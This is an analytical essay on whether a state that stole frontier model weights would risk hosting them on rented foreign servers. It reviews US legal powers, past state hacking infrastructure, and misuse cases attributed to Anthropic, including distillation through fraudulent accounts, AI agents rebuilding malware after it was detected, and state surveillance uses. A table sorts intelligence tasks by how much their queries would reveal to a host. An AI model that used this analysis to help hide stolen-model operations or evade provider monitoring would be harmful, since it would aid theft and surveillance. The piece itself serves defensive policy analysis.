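Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection can continue under existing court orders until 17 March 2027, according to the Banner and Backbone newsletter's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Defense One (2026) asked whether agencies may still add new foreign targets, such as a newly discovered front company. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. A thief could not count on the lapse lasting, and a 1981 presidential order also lets US agencies intercept traffic abroad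 without a provider's help.

Criminal investigators can also use the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over customer data they control, wherever they store it. A judge in Virginia could therefore issue a warrant for files in an American company's data center in Malaysia.

A provider that found stolen weights could not simply send them to the developer. The Stored Communications Act, reproduced by the law firm Combs Waterkotte, forbids a public provider of remote computing to "knowingly divulge" the contents of what customers store with it. The ban has exceptions, including one for protecting the provider's own rights or property, and a warrant overrides it.

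These powers don't reach a Malaysian company with no American business, or Alibaba's site in Johor. There the United States would depend on the host government, which may be willing to help. In 2025, Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed together with American agents. The United States could also hack the servers. The New York Times reported in 2014 that documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers in Shenzhen. A server in China is therefore safer from warrants than one abroad, but it can still be hacked.

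### Rented servers in earlier hacking operations

State hackers have rented foreign servers for years, even in the country they were attacking. When Russian military intelligence broke into the Democratic Party's computers in 2016, it leased machines in Arizona and Illinois and paid for some of its infrastructure in bitcoin. The Justice Department's 2018 indictment named twelve officers and listed days on which they had captured keystrokes and screenshots. Russia accepted a high risk of exposure and kept hacking after it was exposed.

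*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 report on abuse of its Claude models, describes a more recent group that kept its malware on disposable hosting servers, which were even easier to replace. The group's methods match those of the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. When security software detected one of its tools, AI agents rebuilt and retested it.

Hackers who lose one of these servers lose a few hours of work, but a state could lose an advantage it can't rebuild if a rival obtained its stolen frontier model. A state that treats servers as disposable for hacking may therefore be unwilling to put model weights on them.

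A better comparison is a hacking tool that its owner badly wants to keep. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools that belonged to the NSA. Reuters reported the following month that investigators were focusing on the theory that an NSA operative had left them on a remote computer by mistake, where Russian hackers found them. The NSA has never publicly confirmed this. If the theory is right, even a very careful agency lost closely guarded files by leaving them on a machine it did not control.

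Rented GPUs have also appeared in military work. Anthropic describes a Russian team that was building software for a swarm of attack drones and rented a GPU host to train a target-recognition model on public combat footage from Ukraine. The team seems to have been freelancers rather than a state body, and Anthropic could not verify its claims of government funding. Because the footage was public, the team had much less to lose if the host inspected its files than a state with stolen weights would.

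### China's caution about foreign chips and data

China's state secrets law forbids connecting computers that hold classified material to the internet or any other public network. An intelligence agency that sent intercepted messages to a rented server in Malaysia would break this law unless a senior official had approved a special arrangement. Companies also need a security assessment from the internet regulator before sending "important data" abroad.

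Chinese officials have also warned against American chips. They summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. According to an August 2025 Bloomberg report, they also discouraged companies from using that chip, especially for government or national security work. In November 2025, Reuters reported that new data centers with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips.

These policies also help Chinese chip makers, so they are weaker evidence of fear than they seem. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes on AI risk, says Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying H200s in order to protect its chip industry.

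Chinese companies have been willing to put their models on foreign machines. ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, according to 80,000 Hours, and the engineers who carried training data to Malaysia in suitcases planned to build the model there and fly home with it. The host could in principle have copied the new weights, but many Chinese companies publish their weights, so they have little reason to worry about copying. Their behaviour is better evidence of their commercial needs than of how an agency would treat a secret model.

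### What Anthropic learned from other people's queries

Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as their own. In one ten-day period, it says, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Both companies allegedly used such exchanges to train their own models.

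Anthropic attributes much larger totals to the two companies, with over 23 million exchanges for Moonshot between May and July 2026 and over 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July. These totals include all the distillation Anthropic observed, so they do not show how many customers' requests reached Claude.

Some of those customers worked for governments:

- A Moonshot user, probably affiliated with China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), uploaded surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including cameras outside PLA facilities.
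- A DeepSeek user handling data for an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry exposed working passwords for a government database.
- Engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police used DeepSeek for a tool that compares people's movements with police records.

Anthropic competes with both companies and has not published the underlying records. Reuters, in a story carried by ThePrint, presents the relaying as an allegation. If Anthropic is right, these users trusted a Chinese supplier and their data still reached an American company. The PLA user's supplier seemed safe, and nothing on the screen would have shown otherwise. A state that rents chips through a front company or a friendly cloud would also depend on the honesty of every company in between.

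Other officials used Claude directly. A Chinese state security bureau used it for daily briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote a manual on using it this way. Two units linked to Iran's security forces used 16 accounts between them to work on a surveillance case system, and one gave Claude the system's source code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who worked for the Chinese state, and Fortune (2025) reports that they used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 targets.

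Others kept more of their work on their own systems. Mali's intelligence service had a contractor use Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran local models on-premises and kept working after Anthropic banned the contractor. A Chinese military researcher also ran a model on an internal network, but still used Claude to build targeting software and changed the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

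Anthropic can only report on users of its service whom it caught. An agency that kept everything on its own machines would never appear in such a report, so the cases show that some state users are careless, but not that most are. Anthropic can also read queries more easily than a company that rents out bare servers, because Anthropic runs the model, while the rental company would have to look inside the servers.

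### Which states would need foreign chips

A Chinese intelligence agency could get 48 chips without much trouble. It would have difficulty running a very large service, because Chinese companies are also competing for chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI as China.

A Chinese AI company, by contrast, might want stolen weights to produce training data without needing fake accounts. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba exchanged over 151 million messages with Claude between May and July. If each reply averaged 2,000 tokens, about 34 eight-chip B200 servers could have produced the replies in the same time, at the cautious speed used earlier for Mistral Large 4. Alibaba has far more chips than that in China.

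A company that sold the stolen model to customers around the world would need foreign capacity. But the model's original developer could then open an account and test the model, and the company could lose foreign customers, investors and suppliers if the theft were discovered.

Russia has fewer chips, though probably enough for a small unit. In 2021 the largest supercomputer at Yandex, a Russian technology company, had 1,592 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, with 80 GB of memory each. On the earlier assumptions, 40 of these could hold Mistral Large 4 and the analysts' 200 agents, though they would run more slowly than B200s. To do much more, Russia would have to use chips abroad or take them from its own companies. Renting from a Chinese provider would mean trusting Chinese intelligence with its targets.

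Neither Iran nor North Korea is known to have many advanced chips, so they might need foreign ones to run even a modest service. Both are already under heavy sanctions, so they would lose less than other states if somebody found the server. North Korea has also long placed hackers and IT workers abroad. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and 48 B300s would cost a small fraction of that, at $3 million a year.

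The states with the least reason to avoid foreign servers are therefore also the ones that need them most. They may be less able to steal a frontier model themselves, but they could buy or receive a copy from whoever did.

### Which jobs a state could send abroad

A careful agency would divide its work by how much the queries reveal.

| Task | What a reader of the queries would learn | Where a careful agency would run it |
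|---|---|---|
| Sorting public posts and news | Which people and subjects the state is watching | Abroad, if chips are short |
| Writing training data for another model | Little about the state's targets | Abroad, if chips are short |
| Searching software for flaws | The flaws, in time to fix them | At home |
| Breaking into a network | The target, the tools and stolen passwords | At home |
| Reading intercepted messages | Whose messages the state can intercept | At home |

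Real agencies have not been this careful. Both the Chinese group and the suspected Midnight Blizzard hackers used Claude in live break-ins, which let Anthropic see their targets. Running a stolen model on a rented server would have been more private.

The table also leaves out the risk to the weights, which the host could copy whatever the task. A state that only wants to sort news articles can avoid that risk by renting a server and running an open-weight model, whose weights are already public. According to 80,000 Hours, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. The stolen model is worth using mainly for tasks where that lead matters, such as finding software flaws before anyone else does, and the state would want to protect its queries in most of those tasks.

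### Whether the risks would stop a state

The best reason to think deterrence holds is that a state may not need foreign servers for a small job and might attract attention by using them for a large one. China can run a small job on its own chips, and Russia probably can too, so for them a foreign server adds risk with little benefit. A job too big for their own chips would need hundreds or thousands of rented ones, which might prompt questions from lenders, chip sellers and BIS. The agency that stole the model would also want to protect it, since every additional copy gives the developer another chance to discover the theft.

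Even so, parts of a government might use foreign servers. An agency may guard the weights closely at first, but other offices will want to use them, and some will lack chips. Getting time on a government cluster could take months, while a contractor with a company abroad could rent a server within a week. Anthropic suspects, with low to medium confidence, that contractors ran two of the Chinese operations it describes. A contractor might care more about cost and delivery dates than about a rival intelligence service reading the queries.

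Getting caught has also had little consequence. One reseller platform that served researchers at civilian and military institutions was back on Claude within days of a ban. Replacing an account is much easier than recovering a secret, but people used to losing accounts may not take enough extra care with the weights.

The argument for deterrence seems stronger for a Chinese agency in the first months after a theft. It gets weaker as copies spread to contractors, and it was never very strong for North Korea or Iran.

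A confirmed theft could settle whether a particular state avoids foreign servers if investigators found where the stolen model was running. If it was on a rented foreign server while the state had suitable chips free at home, the risks described here did not deter the state. If investigators seized the state's rented hacking servers and found that they only passed requests back to a model at home, the state was willing to risk its tools abroad but not the weights.

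Investigators could check whether state hackers run open-weight models on rented GPU servers during live break-ins. Hackers who do this have already accepted that the host might read their queries, which leaves the risk to the weights as the main reason to keep a stolen model at home. Police and security companies already examine servers they seize from hackers, so they could look for this now, before any such theft comes to light.
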